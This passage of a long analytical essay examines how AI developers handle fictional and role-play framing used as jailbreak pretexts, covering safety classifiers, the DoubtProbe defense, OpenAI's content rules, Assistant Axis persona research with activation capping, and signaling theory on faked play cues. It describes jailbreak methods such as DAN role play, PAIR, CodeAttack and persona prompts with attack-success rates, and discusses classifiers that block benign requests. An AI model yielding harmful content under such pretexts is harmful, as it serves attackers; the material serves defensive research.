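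A developer must also decide where to set the threshold. In 2026, Anthropic described how it had done this for the cybersecurity classifiers that accompany its model Claude Fable 5, which sort uses into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes breaking into systems and building working exploits, which both criminals and professionals hired to test a company's security do. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tends to favor defenders. Benign use includes everyday work such as debugging and installing security patches.

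Anthropic intends to block every prohibited use. For high-risk dual use, it writes that legitimate and harmful cases are separated by context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization. It still expects to block these requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. So Anthropic agrees that the frame matters but ignores it because it can't verify the frame from a prompt.

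The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users. Classifiers are only one layer of defense, alongside the model's own training, access controls and later monitoring.

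### DoubtProbe: rebuilding the request

A system can also look for harmful content in the request before anyone sees an answer. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but rearrange it, for example by scattering its parts through computer code. The chatbot can put the parts back together, but a safety check that looks for a plain harmful instruction won't find one.

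DoubtProbe runs two checks at once. The first has three steps:

1. A language model turns the original request, Q, into a structured outline, S, that lists its parts.
2. Another step writes a new request, Q̂, from the outline alone, without access to the original.
3. A comparator looks at all three and asks whether anything important got lost or weakened on the way.

DoubtProbe can catch a disguised request even when the outline doesn't expose the trick. If the disguise causes the first step to miss a dangerous detail, the second step can't restore it, because it rebuilds the request from the outline alone. The comparator can then detect that the detail is missing from the rebuilt request. The second check, a semantic audit, assesses whether the meaning of the original request is unsafe. DoubtProbe blocks the request if either check flags it.

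Meanwhile, the chatbot starts writing its answer, which the system holds back until the verdict arrives. In a small test, running everything in parallel added only about 5% to the response time.

The researchers tested DoubtProbe with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table compares the full system with each check on its own. PAIR uses one model to keep rewording a request until another model answers it, and CodeAttack hides requests in code and similar structures.

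| | No defense | Rebuilding only | Semantic audit only | Full DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, DAN role play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Attack success, CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (average) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Across all the attack tests, the average success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The full system wrongly refused 2.2% of 805 ordinary instructions and 1.6% of 775 harmless requests that look suspicious. With Llama 3.1 in place of Qwen, those refusal rates were 6.8% and 2.3%. Neither set was designed to test genuine requests for fiction, so these figures are weak evidence of how often DoubtProbe would refuse a novelist.

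The defense is weakest against role play, by a wide margin, because reconstruction leaves a story intact. An outline of the padlock request would list an old burglar, an apprentice and a complete, correct lesson, so the rebuilt request would have the same content. The defense then depends on the semantic audit to flag the lesson despite the story around it. Three of the other defenses in the comparison did better on the DAN prompts, but they refused between 59% and 96% of harmless requests on average.

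Even the 24.9% is hard to explain. On the DAN prompts, rebuilding alone lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points and the semantic audit alone lowered it by 10.2. If the full system blocks whatever either check blocks, the success rate should have been about 32%. Differences between runs may explain the better result, but that would make the true figure for role play rather uncertain.

These tests used fixed attack prompts. Three automated attacks that could revise their prompts against the full system succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests.

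### What OpenAI's rules say about stories

Developers' written rules show how far they are prepared to ignore the frame. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI says they don't yet fully do so. The rules described here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt largely with teenage users, and mention no change to the rules on dangerous instructions.

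Those rules are close to a pure content standard. The model should not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override this. There are no exceptions for context, such as a historical or informational purpose. Putting forbidden content into another language or a cipher counts as providing it directly. Posing the request as a hypothetical doesn't make it acceptable either. One example opens with "Suppose" and asks how to multiply a dangerous pathogen, and the right response is a refusal. Only sexual content involving minors is off limits in every circumstance, and the document explicitly includes fiction in that ban.

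The one exception for dangerous material also follows from judging the content. The model may translate or summarize a text that the user pastes in, because the user already has it. It may not fill in missing steps or correct mistakes, because that would add information the text didn't contain.

OpenAI lets a story change the model's language and mood, but not whether the model gives working instructions. The model should go along with role play and creative writing without insisting on a balanced view. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. Gore and erotica, which the model normally avoids, can be acceptable in an artistic context.

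Policies that judge content still take stated intent into account. OpenAI wants the model to refuse a user who says they are building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, but to answer a user who only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, even though the geometry is the same. The stated reason is that helping after a user declares illicit intent would implicitly endorse it. Safe-completion training has a similar rule that the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to do harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

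This gives people with bad intentions a reason to hide them, or to tell a story instead. OpenAI accepts some of that. In its example, a model refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tells a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats the thief's deception as human misuse rather than a fault in the model. Restricting the content limits the harm, because even a real shopkeeper gets the list without detailed instructions.

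When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the user means well. It should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It therefore shouldn't test the padlock user's honesty by asking what the scene is for, although it could still ask this to help it write a better scene.

### When the harm is in the use

The padlock story is an easy case for judging content because a model can leave out the method and still tell the story. Threatening letters are harder, because a kidnapper's note in a thriller has to contain the threat. The note should frighten the reader, and the same words would frighten a real family if somebody sent them.

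Jokes have the same problem. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and the model should oblige with jokes about his height and hairline. If a colleague sent him the same jokes every morning without being asked, it would be harassment, even though the text was identical.

OpenAI's rule on political persuasion does not trust what users say about themselves. In one example, a man describes his age, his daughters and his interest in AI, and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments but not ones tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule treats sincere requests and pretexts alike, as the content view recommends. But the model still has to consider whom the text is for, since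 it may write a persuasive speech for a general audience.

Harmless content can be dangerous in context when the user may be at risk of self-harm. In another of the document's examples, someone says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. Naming any hardware store would answer the question correctly, and a classifier looking for dangerous instructions would find none. OpenAI wants the model to respond to the possible crisis instead.

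Age can matter as much as circumstances. In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse violent or sexualized immersive role play and any role play involving self-harm. According to OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections*, the safety of teenagers comes first even when it conflicts with other goals. The worry is the role play itself, which can draw a teenager in even if it doesn't teach them how to do anything harmful, so a defense that ignored the frame would miss the source of the harm.

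This difference may show up in GPT-5's test results. OpenAI reports that the faster version of GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor on requests for illicit advice, which the company credits to safe-completion, but significantly worse on hateful threats. Many things changed between the two models, so this doesn't show that safe-completion handles threats badly, only that its success with instructions didn't carry over to threats.

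### Keeping the strict rule for the gravest subjects

Some honest users also need the details that a content rule removes. Without them, the crime novelist whose readers pick locks as a hobby writes a less convincing chapter. Security professionals lose more, because they can't do their job with a general overview. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, along with criminal attacks.

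Defenders of content rules can reply that the rules don't have to cover every subject. A model could refuse operational detail on a few subjects where one misuse might kill many people, and trust the frame elsewhere. This seems right for biological weapons. A thriller about a stolen pathogen doesn't need a protocol, so honest writers lose very little if the model refuses to give one, while giving one to the wrong person could be catastrophic. Legitimate biologists do lose something, though they can turn to colleagues and journals.

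Deciding which subjects are grave enough requires some measure of severity. Anthropic has published a draft of one for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the last. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** On how many different tasks or targets does it work?
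- **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

None of the questions is about whether the jailbreak used a story. A science-fiction plot and a coded message that extract the same exploit would provide the same capability gain. The plot could still score higher overall because it is easy to share and takes no special skill to reuse.

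Severity on this scale also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero. By this logic, a lesson on a common padlock that any hobbyist could find in a library would hardly count, and the model would have little reason to withhold the details from the novelist.

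But a scale based on capability gain measures only how dangerous information is. The kidnapper's note would score zero, since anyone can write a threat without help, and so would a violent role play that draws in a lonely fifteen-year-old. Strict rules for a few subjects can keep a pathogen protocol out of a thriller, but for the note and the role play, the model still has to consider who is asking and what they are likely to do with the answer.

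## The case for keeping the model separate from the character it plays

Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests as one character, a helpful assistant. If a user gets the model to answer as a burglar instead, the refusals may not carry over, because the model learned them as the assistant. A third defense therefore tries to make the model remain the assistant while it plays any other character, as an actor can play a murderer without hurting anyone.

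If this separation worked, the model wouldn't have to refuse role play or guess why the user wanted it. It might also help when violent role play draws in a lonely teenager, because a model that still acts as the assistant while playing a character could step out of the part when the user seems to be in trouble.

### The person, the player and the character

Fine (1983), in *Shared Fantasy*, applied Goffman's frames to people who play tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. He distinguished the person, who has a life outside the game, from the player, who knows the rules and rolls the dice, and the character, who lives in an invented world where neither that life nor the game exists. When a thief opens a padlock, the player rolls, the referee announces the result, and nobody at the table needs to know how to pick a lock.

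Players make the quick switches between levels that Fine observed even when they are deeply absorbed in the game, according to *Shared Fantasy*, First Person Scholar's review of the book. But keeping the levels apart takes some work. *Role Playing and Playing Roles* (2004), based on forty interviews and about ninety hours of observation, describes players negotiating the boundaries between person, player and persona.

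Chatbots are worse than good players at keeping a character from using knowledge that only the player has. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found that models frequently answer questions far beyond the abilities of the character they are playing, so an apprentice who has never touched a lock might recite the whole method for picking one. Chatbot role-play also has no equivalent of the dice roll, so whatever the character does appears as text that the user can keep.

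### Who the actor is

After a tabletop game, a player goes back to being themselves, but it is less clear what a chatbot goes back to when it stops playing a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the helpful assistant is itself a role the model plays. A language model continues text, so if the text begins by describing a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The user's messages then add to this description or overwrite it, and can lead the model into a very different role.

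Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues. Because a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", a jailbreak doesn't reveal a hidden true self.

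The defense could still have an actor despite this, because the paper is mainly about models that have only learned to continue text, and later training could make one role much more stable than the others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate a huge cast of people and fictional characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They leave open whether the underlying model has any goals beyond the Assistant's. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that if a model has a self at all, it is this character. The defense then doesn't need a true self, as long as the Assistant stays active while the model plays the burglar.

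Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found signs of this in a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B. They had it answer as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and had it write stories. They examined its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for features that produce assistant-like behavior. Many of these features stayed active during role play. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings appeared in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog. Story characters had almost none of these features in the middle and later layers. But the four personas were harmless, so the Assistant might persist less when the model plays a criminal.

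### Measuring distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. They asked three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 answers. Another model judged which answers took on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over those answers to get a point for each role in a space with thousands of dimensions.

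In all three models, the roles varied most along a direction that ran from characters like bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles. Even before assistant training, two models wrote more often in the voice of therapists and consultants when the researchers pushed them along this axis.

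Pushing the finished models along the axis also changed how they played roles. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba as its developer. It claimed to come from São Paulo after being pushed away from the Assistant.

The researchers tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question. The persona jailbreaks succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, while the bare questions got harmful answers in only 0.5% to 4.5%. The persona clearly made the difference, unlike in the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, where models often answered the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. Pushing the models toward the Assistant character made harmful answers much rarer. The models usually gave a harmless response instead of refusing. Llama, for example, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage when playing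 an eco-extremist.

In a separate experiment, the model received a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. Across 2,750 first turns, the model's distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

Models also moved away from the Assistant persona when nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. This could matter in long role play with companion chatbots.

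The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual loss of control. The meaning of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Ordinary practical questions could also bring a model back to the Assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker dealing in inside information and answered several unethical questions. After a series of requests for explanations, it had returned to that range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

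### Activation capping

Pushing a model toward the Assistant all the time could make it worse at other tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far away. At each layer where they apply it, the activations change like this:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v for the Assistant Axis and τ for a threshold. The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and a higher value means the model is closer to the Assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that v has a length of one.

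Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum. If the model's position is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. Suppose τ is 10. At a position of 13, the difference is 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. At a position of 4, the difference is −6, and subtracting −6 times v moves the model up by 6, to 10. The cap changes the model's position only along the axis, so the model can in principle keep talking about burglars.

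The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their sample answers, which was roughly the Assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports a drop of roughly 50% in its summary. The models did about as well as before on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. When the researchers reran the broker conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives.

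That is very close to an actor who stays an actor, but many jailbreaks still succeeded. If they originally worked at least 65% of the time, a 60% reduction leaves a success rate of about 26% or more, far above the rate for the bare questions. Lu and colleagues chose this setting because it did well on these tests, so the improvement might be smaller on new jailbreaks. They tested capping only on Qwen and Llama, neither of which was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments.

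Later work has reproduced part of the result. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen from just 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.964, where 1 would mean the same direction. They then combined a well-known persona jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering the model toward the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. The study used constant steering rather than capping and tested one of the same models as the original work, but it suggests that the axis doesn't depend on the exact list of roles.

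### What distance leaves out

A persona's distance from the Assistant doesn't by itself show how harmful its answers will be. Lu and colleagues found that a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Position correlates with harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in them.

Lu and colleagues make the more modest claim that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible. Even if many distant characters are harmless, a model that stays close should rarely be dangerous. But much legitimate fiction happens far from the Assistant. The roles least like Qwen's default include the poet, the pirate and the comedian, and the least similar traits include "flippant" and "goofy". Requests for a particular authorial voice also push models away from the Assistant. A cap that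 restrains a model playing the demon could therefore also restrain one playing a comedian.

Measuring which character the model is moving toward might help. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated a direction associated with an evil character, while failed direct requests hardly activated it. However, the researchers had trained these models to act evil, either always or after a trigger, so the signal may be weaker in an ordinary chatbot.

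Language also affects the measurement. Yoo and colleagues built axes in 31 languages and found that similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default answer fell below the threshold set for English. The cap would therefore tend to intervene when somebody asked for a recipe in Swahili, even though the model wasn't playing a character.

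A model can also treat people badly while staying in character as the Assistant. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen on invented documents in which most users of AI were trying to exploit others. These copies attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. Capping did little to reduce this distrust. An Assistant with these beliefs would probably mistake the writer of the heist scene for a thief.

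### The helpful author

The bigger problem for this defense is that the model can write the pretext story without taking on a persona. If the user asks for a story about a burglar's lesson, the model can write it in the third person, as a conscientious assistant careful to get every step right. The jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tested all told the model to take on a persona, so their results don't show whether capping would stop a model from writing the padlock story with a working method. Practical how-to requests even tend to keep a model close to the Assistant persona.

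*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also treats the two kinds of attack differently, because a fictional frame doesn't give the model a persona. A defense that strengthened refusal reduced the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5%, but persona role play still worked 30% of the time. In a separate test on role play, the researchers compared several changes to the activations:

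| Change to the activations | Role-play attack success |
|---|---|
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Do both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona removed the character from the request without making the model refuse it. The paper focuses on models with a different architecture from most chatbots, and the persona and refusal directions were related differently in the two architectures, so the exact numbers may not apply to most chatbots. But the results fit the idea that a model needs a reason to refuse as well as a stable character.

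In ordinary role play, models may stay largely separate from their characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models play people from the past and challenged them on false beliefs common at the time. The models often gave up the belief but stayed in character. After basic training on a persona, they defended such beliefs 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that a model can comply with a harmful request in role play even when its own reasoning acknowledges the risk, so a model can remain separate from its character and still give a harmful answer.

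### What villains cost

Keeping the Assistant present could make the fiction worse, and the four benchmarks wouldn't show this because none of them tests role play or creative writing. Some evidence suggests that models already struggle to play villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally among four moral levels. Another model deducted points whenever a performance didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

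The drop was largest for the egoists, who would probably include the old burglar. Models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression, even though the prompt described them as expert actors. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but they compared finished models that differed in many other ways. None of these studies tested whether capping makes the problem worse. A good test would give capped and uncapped models the same villains to play and have writers judge the scenes.

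*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) goes further and tries to make a chosen persona hard to bring out even when the user asks for it. This might be reasonable for a persona that serves only to break rules, but doing it to every criminal persona would make the model much less useful to a crime novelist.

A narrator may be a better compromise. In *RoleBreak*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that make a role-playing chatbot fall out of character, which is a failure for someone enjoying the story. Adding narration around the dialogue kept the characters more consistent than refusing did. In the padlock story, a narrator could describe the old man's hands moving too quickly for the apprentice to follow.

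### Training the actor

Capping changes a finished model while it runs, but developers can also try to build the separation into training. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. They apply the same reasoning to models trained to write insecure code, which can become malicious in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the model is then just following instructions.

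Developers could likewise train a model on clearly marked performances of villains, so that it learns to play them without becoming villainous. But this wouldn't teach it to withhold a working method for causing harm. It might even learn that anything is acceptable once somebody has announced a performance, which is what a person using role-play as a pretext would do.

Two newer approaches aim at safety directly. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) aims to make a model's safety independent of its persona through adversarial self-play, in which the model repeatedly finds and corrects its own weaknesses. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model itself, noting earlier findings that prompting a model with a positive persona gives limited protection. Developers who train in a role also have to be careful about the model's other training data. In *Story Imprinting*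 (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant still picked up traits from characters it resembled.

Another option is to leave the main persona unchanged and check its output separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona to review what the main one has written. In 30 jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main persona, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. When the attacks also targeted the reviewer, an automated attacker needed an average of four attempts to get a harmful answer approved.

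## The case that signals of play are too easy to fake

Signs of play are useful evidence only if people who aren't playing send fewer of them. In a chat window, anyone can send them. A thief can type that a scene is for a novel as easily as a novelist can, and has more to gain from being believed. On this view, a model should give a story, a role or a "just kidding" almost no weight as evidence of what the user intends.

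Biologists and economists have long studied when it makes sense to believe a claim that anyone can make. Broadly, they hold that a signal stays informative if faking it has a downside for the sender, or if the sender and receiver want roughly the same outcome.

### Costly signals

As *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* explains, senders who lack some quality would sometimes gain by pretending to have it. If they give the same signal as senders who do have it, the receiver can't tell them apart. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are honest because they burden the sender. Only a male in good condition could carry a peacock's train, for example, so a peahen could trust it. Zahavi called this the handicap principle, and a later mathematical model by Alan Grafen seemed to confirm it.

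Many biologists still cite the handicap principle, but Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous. Numerous studies have looked for the predicted handicaps and failed to find them, according to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. Even the peacock's train doesn't hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones. On the newer account, trade-offs keep signals honest. An honest signal may handicap its sender very little, but a cheat must stand to lose more than they would gain by sending it.

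The correction helps chatbot developers because they don't have to make novelists do something difficult to prove that they are novelists. They need only find a signal that is easy for a novelist to give but would leave an impostor worse off. Typing "this is for my novel" doesn't qualify, because an impostor loses nothing by typing it.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines cheap talk, a term from economics, as messages that nobody can verify and that the sender can falsify without any direct penalty. Cheap talk can still convey some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender with private information and a receiver whose response affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its approach, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

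A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a writer knows how much technical detail a padlock scene needs, θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants the language model to supply exactly θ, but writers like to have a bit more than they need, so the writer wants θ + b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount supplied and the amount it wants.

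If the writer reported an exact number, they would add b to it, and the developer would learn to subtract b. But the writer may be able to say "a little" or "a lot" and be believed. Let x be the boundary between the two. The model answers each message with the middle of the range it covers, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. A writer exactly at the boundary has to be equally happy with either answer, so the amount they want must lie halfway between the two:

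x + b = ½ · [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. Senders who say "a little" get 0.15 and those who say "a lot" get 0.65. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and no message is believable, so the receiver does best to ignore everything the sender says. Economists call this babbling.

An honest writer's interests differ little from the developer's (b is small), so the writer's words carry some information. A thief wants the whole method, whatever the scene needs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, covers both extremes. The sender can reveal everything and be believed when sender and receiver want the same thing, but talk conveys no information when one side's gain is the other's loss. The developer and the thief are close to the second extreme, at least where the working method is concerned. The model receives messages from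 both writers and thieves, and the thieves can use whatever words have worked for the writers.

### How a cue loses its value

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change the model's estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of honesty after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

A cue's likelihood ratio is the share of honest requests that contain it divided by the share of pretexts that do. For example, if a remark about the padlock scene's purpose in the plot appears in 40% of honest requests but only 10% of pretexts, its ratio is 4. If nine in ten requests for padlock stories are honest, the odds that a request is honest start at 9 to 1 and rise to 36 to 1 when it contains the remark.

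Attackers who notice this will start mentioning the plot too. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if honest writers don't change what they write.

| Pretexts that contain the cue | Likelihood ratio | Odds that a request with the cue is honest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 36 to 1 | 97.3% |
| 20% | 2 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 40% | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90.0% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% |

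If attackers include a cue that they are playing as often as honest users do, the cue doesn't help a model tell the two groups apart. If attackers include it more often, it becomes evidence of an attack and starts to count against the people who use it honestly.

The probabilities in the table stay high, but small changes in them can matter. If helping one thief does 20 times as much harm as disappointing one writer, the model should give the details only when the odds of honesty are better than 20 to 1. The original cue gives better odds than that, but it no longer does once a fifth of pretexts contain it.

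Even with a ratio of one, nine in ten of these requests are still honest. A frame that anyone can fake doesn't help the model tell honest people from the rest, but it also gives the model no reason to think worse of people who ask for stories.

The more easily attackers can copy a cue, the sooner it becomes unreliable. Shen and colleagues found more than a thousand jailbreak prompts circulating online in 2023, so a cue that works for one person can soon work for many. Keeping the cue secret helps only for a while, because each answer or refusal helps attackers infer what the model responds to. Retraining the model on new cues may not be a lasting fix either, if the research group Icaro Lab is right that the supply of possible frames is inexhaustible.

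*The Frame Problem, part 2*, an essay from Sprocket Security, a company that tests clients' systems by attacking them, takes a more absolute view. It argues that a model can't tell shared fiction from what Goffman called a fabrication, because it has no independent way to check what the user claims, and so could always be inside a fabrication that it can't detect. This is an opinion rather than a finding, and it treats detection as all or nothing. A model that can't check a claim could still learn something from a cue that attackers haven't yet copied.

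### When coyotes cheat

If play signals were this easy to fake, we would expect animals to fake them, since a false bow could be useful. Bekoff and Allen (1997) report in *Intentional Communication and Social Play* that coyotes respond differently to a threat if a play signal came before it, so a coyote that bowed and then attacked might catch its partner off guard.

Bekoff says in Time's *Honor Among Beasts* that some coyotes signal play and then try to fight or mate, but that if they do it enough, "they can't get other animals to play." He writes in Live Science's *For a Dog, Play Means Play (Usually)* that this kind of cheating is very rare among dogs.

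There is little evidence that play signals are too easy to fake. Bekoff could recall only a few deceptive signals in thousands of bouts of play, but he knew of no study that had counted them. They would also be hard to count, because when a play bow leads to a fight, an observer can't easily tell whether the animal meant to attack all along or the game got out of hand.

The play bow's reliability as a signal doesn't seem to come from being hard to perform. Bekoff and Allen note that very young pups already perform it in its standard form, with little sign of having to learn it. The bow puts the head in a low, unthreatening position, but it is also a stable posture from which a dog can easily move in many directions. This fits the newer signaling theory, in which a reliable signal can be easy to produce as long as cheats suffer for it later.

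A coyote pup that attacks after a play bow suffers for it because it has to find a playmate the next day among the same few littermates, who remember. Its reputation may not spread beyond them, since nobody knows whether animals avoid cheats they have only watched. The partner can also walk away. Some of the behavior that goes with the bow is physically risky too. A strong animal that lets a weaker one get on top gives up an advantage and will be hurt if the other bites.

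Losing playmates may have serious consequences, though the evidence is indirect. A Scientific American article on fair play reports that young coyotes that play unfairly often leave the pack, and are up to four times more likely to die than those that stay. In Bekoff's seven-year study in Grand Teton National Park, more than 55% of yearlings that drifted away from their group died, compared with fewer than 20% of those that stayed. But Bekoff wasn't sure that play was the reason, and a pup may play little without having cheated.

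An anonymous chat has none of these restraints. A user whose pretext fails can open a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the last one. Nobody risks physical injury when a user fakes a frame. The model can refuse, but the user decides whether to try again and can leave as soon as the answer arrives.

Drongos, African birds that steal food, are a closer match for jailbreakers than coyotes are. Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* describes how a drongo that sees a meerkat with a gecko may give a false alarm call. The meerkat runs for safety, leaving the gecko for the drongo to eat. Such thefts provide nearly a quarter of drongos' food by weight. Animals that hear too many false alarms stop responding, so drongos vary the call, much as attackers reword a prompt that has stopped working.

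Meerkats put up with false alarms because most alarms are true and ignoring a true one could be fatal. A model can be more skeptical because if it gives no weight to an honest frame, the worst that usually happens is that a novelist gets a vaguer scene.

### "Just joking"

People also use play as cover with each other. In *The Logic of Indirect Speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) asked why people hint at things when both sides understand the hint. In one of their examples, a police officer stops a driver. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer will accept it, but an honest one will make an arrest. If the driver says nothing, they get a ticket either way. A hint is better than both because a corrupt officer will take the money, while an honest one may suspect a bribe but can't prove it, and will just write the ticket.

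The padlock joke works the same way. The user gets the method if the model answers and can claim to have been kidding if it refuses. A failed joke carries almost no risk for the user, whereas a blunt request might have drawn attention to the account.

The hint and the joke both protect the speaker from the consequences of being understood, so neither depends on fooling the officer or the model. Getting better at spotting insincere jokes would therefore not help much if the model still needed something like proof before it held back. Unlike the officer, a model can act on suspicion alone, by telling a joke about padlocks that leaves out the method. A user who wanted a laugh loses little, and a user who wanted the method can hardly complain without admitting the joke was an excuse.

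### A fantasy and a manual

American courts have had to decide how much weight to give a frame when the stakes were much higher. In two well-known cases, they looked beyond what people had called their words, but they considered different things in each case.

Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, discussed kidnapping and murdering women he knew on a fetish website. The question in his case was whether the chats were a plan or a shared fantasy. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court agreed with the judge in *United States v. Valle* (2d Cir. 2015).

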